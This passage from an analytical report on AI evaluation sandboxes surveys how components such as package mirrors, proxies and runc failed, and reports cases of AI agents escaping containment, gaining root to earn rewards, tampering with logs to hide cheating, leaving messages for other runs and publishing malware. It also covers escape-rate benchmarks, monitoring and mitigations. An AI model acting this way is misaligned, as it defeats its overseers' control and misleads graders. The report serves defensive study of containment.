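| i915 driver, 2013 | To operate Intel GPUs | Kernel | Memory error | Yes, because the driver ran in the kernel | The overflow |
| QEMU's floppy controller, 2015 | To imitate PC hardware | Those of a host process | Memory error | No | The overflow |
| Shill's web proxy, 2016 | To fetch pages through a chosen network interface | Root | Memory error, reached through the browser's authority | No | The whole proxy |
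| SwiftShader, 2023 | To draw graphics without a working GPU driver | Those of the GPU process | Memory error | No | One way of reaching the error |
| SAP's Istio proxy, 2024 | To filter customers' traffic | Exempt from the firewall rules | Exemption | No | This way past the filter, though Wiz soon found another |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, 2024–25 | To connect containers to GPUs | Root on the host | Lent authority | No | A default feature, which NVIDIA later restored |
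| Amazon's name resolver, 2025–26 | To find Amazon's storage service | Could forward queries to any domain | Lent authority | No | The channel out of Sandbox mode |
| Claude Code's proxy, 2025–26 | To reach approved sites | The host's network access | Conflicting readings | No | The error in checking names |
| Cursor's Python extension, 2026 | To gather information about a project | The user's full rights | Shared writable state, lent authority | No | This route |
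| OpenAI's package mirror, 2026 | To install packages | Internet access and stored credentials | Several kinds | Yes, in some runs | The mirror, from this environment |
| Irregular's test network, 2026 | No component involved | None | Open connection | No | Nothing to patch |

Every component in the table had something the confined program lacked, such as root access or an internet connection, which was usually why the program needed it. Most fixes corrected one error and left the component in place, with the same privileges and the same untrusted input. Only Google and OpenAI removed a whole component.

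### Six kinds of failure

The failures differ in what the confined program could control. With a memory error, it controls data that a component has to parse, and it may gain all of that component's permissions. Memory-safe languages do little to prevent the other five kinds of failure, which are mistakes in logic or configuration.

Conflicting readings occur when one piece of code checks a request and another carries it out, but the two interpret it differently. Each piece can follow its own rules correctly, so a reviewer who examines them separately may find nothing wrong. Claude Code's filter and the operating system, for example, ended a host name at different points. The 2024 NVIDIA flaw was similar, except that the toolkit read the same path twice and the files behind it changed in between.

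An exemption that lets a filter's own traffic through is safe only if the confined program can't acquire whatever identifies the filter. SAP's customers could acquire Istio's user ID, which was exempt.

A component lends its authority to a caller when it does something for the caller that the caller isn't allowed to do directly, as in Hardy's confused deputy and server-side request forgery (SSRF). This can happen without a bug, as it did with Amazon's resolver.

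Shared writable state is anything that one program can change and another program later reads or runs. Examples are the cache of OpenAI's package mirror and the workspace that Cursor's agent shared with the Python extension.

A confined program with an open connection doesn't have to trick any other component. Claude Code's empty allowlist had the same effect, although the cause was a coding error. Open services can also help an attacker later in an attack. OpenAI reports that an agent took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left accessible without a login. The agent got root access inside the customer's container and used it to relay requests. Modal said that its own isolation had held.

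Several cases combine these kinds. In c-ares, two pieces of code read the same escaped dot differently, which caused the memory error. A web page could reach the faulty code because the browser lent it access to local ports. OpenAI's mirror combined lent authority, conflicting readings and shared writable state with an unsafe deserialisation flaw, and fixing one of these left the others in place.

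### Failures of the core

The table can't show whether supporting components are weaker than sandbox cores, because it includes only cases in which something outside the core failed. Cores have failed many times as well. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for coding agents, makes a similar assumption about their relative strength. It assumes that containers and virtual machines will enforce their boundaries, on the expectation that developers will patch new bugs, but treats attacks on an evaluation framework's parsers and network controls as a threat.

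One example is runc, a widely used program that sets up containers. In 2019 a malicious container could overwrite the host's copy of runc, and the attacker's code ran as root the next time the host used runc. In 2024 a bug in runc gave containers a reference to a host directory, through which they could reach the host's files.

Three more flaws followed in November 2025, and Sarai (2025) warned in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that each could lead to a full escape. Linux exposes many kernel settings as special files, and runc has to write to some of them and hide others. In two of the flaws, an attacker could replace a device file with a link while runc was setting up the container, and runc would then give the container write access to the file the link pointed to. The third let an attacker redirect runc's own writes.

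Sarai called the flaws "very easy-to-make logic flaws", and two other container runtimes, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws. The third flaw was a more sophisticated version of one from 2019, which runc's maintainers had fixed only narrowly. The maintainers knew such an attack was possible and had discussed it publicly, but they had not finished a broader fix when others reported the flaw.

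These attacks need a container with custom mounts, which connect chosen files or directories to the container. According to Sarai, organisations that don't run images from untrusted sources are not at risk. An agent that can only run commands in a running container would therefore need another step, as with the NVIDIA flaws.

The shared kernel is a larger problem for containers. Known flaws have let programs overwrite read-only files or gain control of the kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products for access to 14 kernel features and other openings linked to past exploits. Code in Daytona, a product that uses runc, could reach 11 of them, compared with 5 in gVisor. An attack through a reachable feature may still fail, since the kernel may already have a fix. But in a container like Daytona's, any unpatched flaw in these features is in the host's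 own kernel.

OpenAI's incident also included failures in the core. Two agents took over the virtual machines running their containers, and others adapted a public exploit for a Linux flaw to escape one of the mirror's containers. The socket flaw that Chrome's renderers could reach in 2025 was also in the core.

The runc flaws also show that a sandbox's core can be hard to separate from its supporting components. Runc is part of the core because it sets up the isolation, but like NVIDIA's toolkit, it runs with high privileges and handles files that an untrusted image can influence. The developers of both programs made the same kind of mistake, which let an attacker change what a path led to while the program was using it. The i915 driver is another borderline case, since it supported the GPU but ran in the kernel.

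### How often AI models break each layer of a container

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measures how well AI models can attack a container. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, is the set of AISI exercises mentioned in the first section. Each of the 18 public tasks contains a known weakness that the researchers planted. The agent is told that it has to escape but not which weakness is present, and it succeeds if it reads a secret file outside the container.

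The researchers gave each model five attempts per task and reported averages by difficulty. Averaging their results by layer instead gives the following success rates. The token limit caps how much text a model can process in one attempt.

| Model | Token limit | Orchestration (4 tasks) | Runtime (8 tasks) | Kernel (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 73% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 25% | 75% | 37% |
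| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 25% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 30% | 78% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 65% | 93% | 87% |

The newer models had forty times the token limit, so some of the improvement in the table comes from the larger limit rather than from the models. The layers also differ in difficulty. Six of the eight runtime tasks involve configuration mistakes, such as giving the container control of Docker, and the other two involve flaws in runc. Opus 4.5 succeeded in every attempt at the six configuration tasks and in none at the two runc tasks. Mythos Preview solved the 2019 runc task in three of five attempts and the 2024 one in all five.

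These rates measure how well a model can exploit a weakness that is already there, not how often real sandboxes have such weaknesses or how often a model would find a new one. They also don't allow a comparison with supporting components. Marchand and colleagues left out flaws in applications, including unsafe deserialisation, because these depend on which software an operator has installed. OpenAI's agents used a flaw of that type to take over the package mirror in July.

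Few benchmarks cover that gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, counts six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks. One of them, SandboxEval, tests whether an evaluation framework allows data leaks, unauthorised file changes or unwanted network access when running a model's code.

### Why published cases are a poor guide to base rates

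Supporting components can cause most escapes even if each is as reliable as the core, because there are more of them. Suppose a sandbox has one core and ten supporting components, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10%. On average, ten out of every eleven flaws would be in a supporting component.

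Attackers also take the easiest route they can find, whether through a supporting component or the core. While developing SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found four unintended ways out of the sandbox. In two of them, a model ignored the planted flaw and logged in to a supporting component, the surrounding virtual machine, which still accepted a default password or a publicly known key. In the other two, models attacked the core through a kernel flaw that was easier to exploit than the intended one.

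Marchand and colleagues report that OpenAI saw something similar in 2024. During a security exercise, its model o1 scanned the network and found Docker's control interface open on the evaluation host. It used the interface to start new containers and read protected files.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) concludes that an evaluation environment must be more secure than the target. If the task is to find a subtle flaw in a well-tested cryptographic library on an ordinary Linux system, escaping the container may be easier than finding the flaw. Such an escape shows which barrier was easiest for that agent to get past in that system, but the same component might have been the strongest barrier in another system.

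Published cases are not a random sample. Researchers look for flaws in products they can get access to, and some companies pay them for certain kinds of finding. Companies may also fix flaws quietly or, as Google did, disclose an incident only after a journalist asks. A product may have no published flaws because nobody has looked for them. One of the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared uses an engine called libkrun, which had no published vulnerabilities. They left it out of their ranking on that measure because they found no academic study of it and its developers ran no public fuzzing.

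The date of a fix is also a poor guide to how long people remained exposed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the projects behind the engines usually had a fix ready when they disclosed a flaw, but products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. One self-hosted product had not changed its default version of Firecracker for 399 days.

A proper comparison would require data on how many sandboxes were in use, how much effort attackers put into each part, and how often they failed. No source cited here provides that data. The cases support the weaker claim that a strong core can't make up for a weak component with access to the outside, but they don't show that a typical proxy or driver has more flaws than a typical core.

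### What changes when the confined program is an AI agent

One difference is that a laboratory may run many attempts in parallel. Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of its attempts, and it solved every task at least once in five tries. Its worst result on any task was one success in five. If its true success rate on that task were 20%, twenty independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. In the original tests, many attempts cost about a dollar each.

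Failed attempts can be easy to notice, however. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model had broken its own sandbox and could not continue. Marchand and colleagues expect such a crash to attract attention in real use. At OpenAI, an outage of the overloaded mirror led responders to find the agents' administrator account. But a system that restarts automatically, as shill did, can give an attacker another chance.

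Agents can also pass on what they learn, as they did on OpenAI's message board. Such information can help. When Marchand and colleagues told models which weakness a container had, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success rate on hard tasks, though GPT-5 improved little once it had a large token budget.

Finally, an evaluation sandbox can fail without an outside attacker, because the agent can already run commands and training may have rewarded it for finding ways round its tasks. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original, but could compare results with a hidden copy. The agent found a way to write files into the environment that held the copy, copied the answer and received a reward.

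These kinds of failure are not new. Tymshare's compiler let users act with its authority decades before any AI agent did, and the new flaws that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory belonged to familiar classes. OpenAI says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

It does expect agents to leave defenders less time, because they can follow several routes at once and build on each other's progress. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in a single worker to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

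## Building evaluation environments that survive a failed component

Most AI evaluations need at least one supporting component, and nobody can rule out an unknown flaw in it. Environment builders can still limit what an agent gains by finding such a flaw. They can remove the component, reduce what it does, cut its connections, or monitor it and stop the run when something goes wrong. Removing it gives the strongest protection but usually limits the evaluation the most.

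### Removing the component

Staff can install every package a task needs before the agent starts and save the result as a container image. If the agent has to choose its own packages, staff can put the package files in a folder inside the container, where the installer will find them. Only the machine that builds the image needs an internet connection, and it finishes before the agent runs, so the agent has no package mirror to attack.

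Builders must also prevent agents from reaching the server that stores the images. OpenAI's agents could plant a false CyberGym image in July because the server that supplied their packages also stored images.

The main drawback is that builders have to guess what an agent will need. A human security tester downloads new tools as the work goes on, and an agent limited to a fixed set may fail a task it could otherwise have completed. For a benchmark like ExploitGym, staff would have to prepare and update images for 898 tasks, some with the large set of tools for building V8.

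Missing tools can also encourage the behaviour that the sandbox is supposed to contain. In one OpenAI training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site, but the site's interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser had root privileges. It used them to give itself root access, changed the time and earned a reward.

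Builders should therefore check that an agent can complete each task with what the image contains. They can do this by running a known solution in the finished image. But some of the hardest tasks have no known solution, and OpenAI's agents were most likely to look for a way out of the sandbox on these tasks.

### A mirror that cannot fetch anything

If agents need a wide choice of packages, a laboratory can host a mirror with a fixed collection of files on a simple file server. When an agent requests a missing package, the server returns an error instead of looking for it elsewhere. The server has no fetching function for an SSRF attack to misuse, and it needs no route to the internet.

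*Agent Sandboxing*, by OpenHands, a company that sells a platform for coding agents, argues that an agent should have no outbound path at all, even through a proxy. Operators would copy the packages they need to an internal server and replace outside services with local imitations. According to OpenHands, an agent that compromises such a server will fail its task but won't escape.

OpenHands suggests Artifactory, the software OpenAI used, as one possible server, so its argument depends on how operators set the server up. They have to turn off remote fetching and use a separate machine to block the server's outbound connections, because an attacker who can run code on the server could turn fetching back on.

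The server should also refuse any request that changes something other agents can see. OpenAI's agents left messages in files and later in folder names, and a public download counter could also carry messages. Storing the packages on a read-only disk prevents permanent changes, but an agent that took over the server could still keep messages in memory until the server restarted.

OpenHands acknowledges that someone has to keep the packages and imitated services up to date. Imitated services also make a test less realistic, because they can give only prepared answers.

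### A separate instance for each run

A laboratory can start a new copy of a component for each run and delete it afterwards. An agent can still attack its own copy, but it will not find messages, stolen keys or tools left by other runs. If each run also has its own credential, the laboratory can use the server's logs to trace each request to a run. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover only one task. The anonymous tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained in July were valid for a year.

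If each agent has a separate copy of the component, one agent might still discover a way to escape, but it could not spread the discovery by leaving instructions there for the others.

Running 1,200 copies of a large product such as Artifactory would be expensive, but a small file server uses few resources. Separating the agents affects the evaluation little unless the laboratory wants to study how they cooperate, in which case it can connect selected agents through a tool that records their messages. OpenAI already has an official collaboration tool for its models.

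### Confining the component and cutting its connections

Some components have to stay online and serve many runs. Operators can run them in separate virtual machines without administrator rights and block functions that agents don't need. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that a program installing packages only downloads files. It doesn't need to use a mirror's administration functions or refresh tokens, so operators can block those requests before they reach the server.

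These restrictions barely affect the evaluation, since the agent gets the same packages as before. But the filter that blocks the requests must parse them the same way the server does. Two parts of Artifactory parsed one request differently, and the same mismatch could occur between a separate filter and the server. Blocking particular functions also has limits. After OpenAI's repairs in early July, agents found other functions within days.

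GitLab, which sells a software development platform, also recommends limiting the mirror's own connections to the registries it serves. An agent that took over the mirror would then be able to reach those registries instead of the whole internet.

The mirror must not be able to change this limit. An attacker with root access to the mirror's machine could remove a firewall rule there, so the rule belongs on a separate network gateway. The mirror also shouldn't store credentials for changing the gateway's settings, since an agent that took over the mirror could use them to remove the limit.

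Even a strict limit leaves a narrow way out if a permitted registry accepts uploads. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, which many mirrors have to contact. A gateway could allow only downloads, but it would have to decrypt and inspect the traffic, making it another complex component. A download request can also carry data in the name of the requested file, much like the DNS lookups in Amazon's service.

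More broadly, GitLab advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were on the public internet. Companies often protect internal services less carefully because they assume outsiders can't reach them. That assumption was wrong at SAP, where several internal services required no password.

### Detecting an escape and stopping the run

Monitoring is the weakest of these measures because it works only after something has gone wrong, but it can catch failures that nobody planned for. GitLab notes that traffic through a package mirror is normally monotonous, with short connections and small downloads. Operators can set alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any use of administration functions.

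OpenAI also monitors the models themselves. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then read its reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can examine the full transcript before the system alerts a person.

Such a system needs several stages because its first check will flag many harmless runs. Anthropic's automated scan for internet access flagged about 2% of its transcripts, and pausing a run for each one would have made work impossible.

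When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. During a live incident in September, it flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That incident apparently involved the run in which an agent queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI now attributes the access to a DNS misconfiguration.

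Eighteen minutes is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but too slow to stop an agent from sending out a password, which it can do in one or two DNS lookups.

An alert also has to lead to action. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received one and let the run continue. Under the company's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists slower training among the drawbacks of the company's changes.

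### When several layers fail together

Combining these measures gives an agent several barriers to overcome. How much safer this makes the environment depends on whether one event can defeat more than one barrier. Suppose an environment has three layers, and each has a 5% chance of failing during an evaluation. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

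or one in 8,000. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a single event that defeats all three at once. The total becomes

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.000125) ≈ 0.0201

or about 2%, which is 160 times higher. Improving the individual layers would barely change this result. If the builders halved each layer's chance of failure, the total would fall only from 2.01% to 2.00%. They would gain much more by finding and removing the shared cause.

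The package mirror was a shared cause of failure at OpenAI. The container, the virtual machine and the outbound controls all had to let agents use it, so an agent that controlled the mirror's requests could bypass all three. An administrator account that can reconfigure every layer is another example.

The risk of an escape also grows with the number of runs. If each run has an independent chance *p* of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

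| Chance of escape per run | In 100 runs | In 10,000 runs | In 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A failure that is unlikely in any one run can become likely over a large evaluation. OpenAI reviewed millions of model runs after its incident, and over that many runs, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per run would probably happen at least once.

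Real failures don't follow this formula exactly. Anthropic initially found six runs among 141,006 in which Claude had reached and compromised outside systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 independent runs would have a 35% chance of at least one such case. But four of the six runs affected the same organisation, and all six depended on an open network. The risk from this cause was therefore zero in a properly closed environment and much higher than average in an open one. Closing the network would have prevented all six incidents, while running fewer tests would only have reduced their number.

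### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening its containment: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI described most of the changes in its August incident report, when some were still in progress.

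| | July 2026 | New arrangement, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Running untrusted code | Containers, at least some of them inside virtual machines | Sandboxes based on virtual machines for all high-risk or untrusted code |
| Controlling the network | Outbound controls that agents could bypass through the mirror | Independent controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster |
| Supplying packages and web pages | Artifactory and WebCache | No Artifactory. High-risk work may use only a cached internet service |
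| Stopping runs | Staff decided whether to stop the run they had traced | Tools to halt runs by type of work, agent or task |

The second network layer probably matters more than the change to virtual machines, which agents had already taken over in July. Separate controls around the cluster should also block internet access for a service that an agent has taken over.

The plan, which OpenAI had published less than four weeks earlier, did not prevent the DNS incident of 20 September. The company went further in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and cuts the entire cluster off from the internet. It also says that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

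According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November announcement, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For other problems, the system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop is the more important change, because in September a person took 18 minutes to start looking at the alert.

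OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that these agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The results suggest that developers should not assume that a virtual machine will always contain an agent.

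Outsiders have checked little of this. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI identify improvements, but OpenAI does not say that CrowdStrike tested the finished system. METR did not examine the company's safeguards. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the work. No outside organisation has published a test of the new network controls, the shutdown time or the monitoring results.

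### Containment in OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have used such arguments. For a sandbox, the argument would have to explain why an agent cannot get out, including through any service it is allowed to contact.

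On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems develop new behaviour that makes them harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should test containment by using versions of the model saved during training to repeatedly attack the sandbox, the research infrastructure and the outer perimeter. They should do the same to every service the model can touch, including an internet cache. Including these services addresses the weakness behind the July incident, since a test of the sandbox alone might not have covered Artifactory.

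The proposal also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. OpenAI included this because some of its models had tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, for example by tampering with message logs or inserting code into the evaluator's container. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that reached its graders and monitors.

Attack tests can provide evidence for a safety case, but supporting a claim of very low risk takes a very large number of attempts. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A laboratory would therefore need about 3,000 failed attempts to support a claim that the success rate is below one in 1,000, and about 3 million for one in a million. This calculation assumes that the attacking model tries as hard as the confined one would. A model that has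 learned to refuse attacks could make a weak sandbox look strong, and a later version may find routes that an earlier one missed.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could meet them and still run a separate evaluation in a less secure environment. They are also OpenAI's proposal, and other developers do not have to follow them.

### Siren and the effect of stating the rules

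A model that chooses to stay inside its sandbox gives a laboratory some protection when the sandbox fails. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test of whether its models make that choice. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Siren contains more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes, from lightly separated environments to full virtual machines. Anthropic deliberately weakened each one with a configuration mistake or a publicly known flaw that was easy to find.

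The agent receives a routine system administration task, which it sometimes cannot complete without leaving the sandbox. Something useful lies outside, such as a password, an important file or an imitation of an internet service. The agent is sometimes urged to search thoroughly or work quickly, but it is never given permission to leave. An agent that leaves the sandbox is still inside an outer one, which has no connection to the real world.

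Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards of its commercial products. The four newest, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, looked outside the sandbox or tried to reach something there in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. Anthropic counted an action as misuse if no reasonable reading of the scenario would have allowed it.

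The researchers then tried several safeguards. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* and The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* report the results for different combinations.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| A description of the sandbox and six rules | Models reached outside 68% to 96% less often |
| A tool for reporting a flaw in the sandbox | The rate of reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
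| The reporting tool and a list of earlier reports | The newest models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios |
| Rules, reporting and a filter that checks each command | Five models misused nothing, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of scenarios |

The rules prohibited agents, for example, from reading the host computer's files or using credentials unrelated to the task, and required them to stop and report when they lacked access. With these rules, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or less, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Written rules therefore worked best on the models that already behaved better. The full set of safeguards also reduced the number of tasks two models completed by about 9%.

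Anthropic acknowledges that these rates don't predict how often agents will escape in ordinary use, because it made the flaws easy to find and the temptations strong. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility in 67% of scenarios, and the other three new models in at least 43%. The two older models did so in 29% and 36%. The models that suspected a test more often also behaved better, but Anthropic cannot tell whether suspicion made them careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the better behaviour.

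iXBT's *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports that Oscar O'Rahilly, one of the researchers, said Claude sometimes followed restrictions better in other experiments when it thought a situation was real. If that is generally true, Siren may make the problem look worse than it is. But when Anthropic reran its earlier incidents, Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite clearer signs that the internet was real.

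Stating the rules takes little effort, so laboratories should do it whenever it doesn't defeat the purpose of the test. But stated rules can't replace containment. If a model misused outside resources in 0.6% of runs, 10,000 runs in similarly weak sandboxes would produce about 60 incidents. Some evaluations also need to measure how a model behaves without such rules. Siren shows how to do this more safely, by putting the weak sandbox inside a closed one.

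### Faster patches or fewer paths

JFrog and other companies drew different lessons from the July incident. JFrog calls the speed of repairs the "leading security factor". It argues that AI models will find unknown flaws faster than people can, so developers should use models to find them first and release fixes immediately. It also notes that its cloud service gets fixes automatically, but customers who run their own servers, as OpenAI did, must install updates themselves.

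OpenHands and GitLab focus more on reducing what an agent can reach. If a mirror has no route to the internet, an agent can't use an unknown flaw in the mirror to get online. GitLab accepts that some workloads need a connected mirror and recommends limits on it, whereas OpenHands would remove the outbound path entirely. All three companies sell products that fit their advice.

Fast patching offers little protection when the confined agent is the first to find a flaw. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog ten days after its agents had first used it, so even an immediate fix would have come too late.

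Patching still matters for components that can't be removed, such as the kernel or hypervisor that every sandbox needs. OpenAI's agents also used a publicly known Linux flaw that a timely update might have fixed. For organisations that needed a connected package server, updating quickly was the main defence against the flaw that attackers began exploiting within days of its publication in August.

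The two approaches are compatible, and JFrog itself advises customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach. But when evaluating a highly capable model, removing unnecessary paths should come first, because it protects against flaws that nobody has reported yet and leaves fewer components to patch.

### What a sealed evaluation can measure

Closing an environment to the internet can make some results more accurate. For a test like ExploitGym, the sandbox can contain the vulnerable program, the documentation and the necessary tools. With internet access, an agent's score would partly measure how well it could find published answers.

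The same test is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the model. Real attackers can read new research, download tools, rent servers and create accounts. An agent tested without these resources may score lower than it would with them, and a laboratory that relied on that score could underestimate the danger. The gap is probably larger for an attack on a whole company than for an attack on a single vulnerable program.

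A saved copy of part of the web can reduce this gap. OpenAI's cached internet service and its offline training environment take this approach. The agent can read the saved pages but can't use them to contact anyone. However, tasks that depend on pages outside the copy will be impossible unless someone notices and adds them.

Mythos 5 decided that the real internet was a simulation and used that belief to justify publishing malware. A model trained mainly on realistic offline copies of the internet might be more likely to make the same mistake if it reached the real one. This risk is plausible but unproven, and it is another reason to prefer a network boundary that works whatever the model believes.

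For tests that need a live service, a person could approve each outbound request. OpenHands recommends such approval for sensitive actions and estimates a 30-second wait for each. That would be manageable for a few runs, but over 10,000 runs with ten requests each, the waits would total more than 800 hours, and tired reviewers might approve requests without reading them.

Laboratories could instead measure how much sealing the environment affects their results by giving agents the same harmless research or programming tasks with a live connection and with an offline copy, then comparing the scores. The difference would not transfer exactly to cyberattacks, but it would give readers some idea of how much lower a sealed evaluation's scores might be than those from a live connection.
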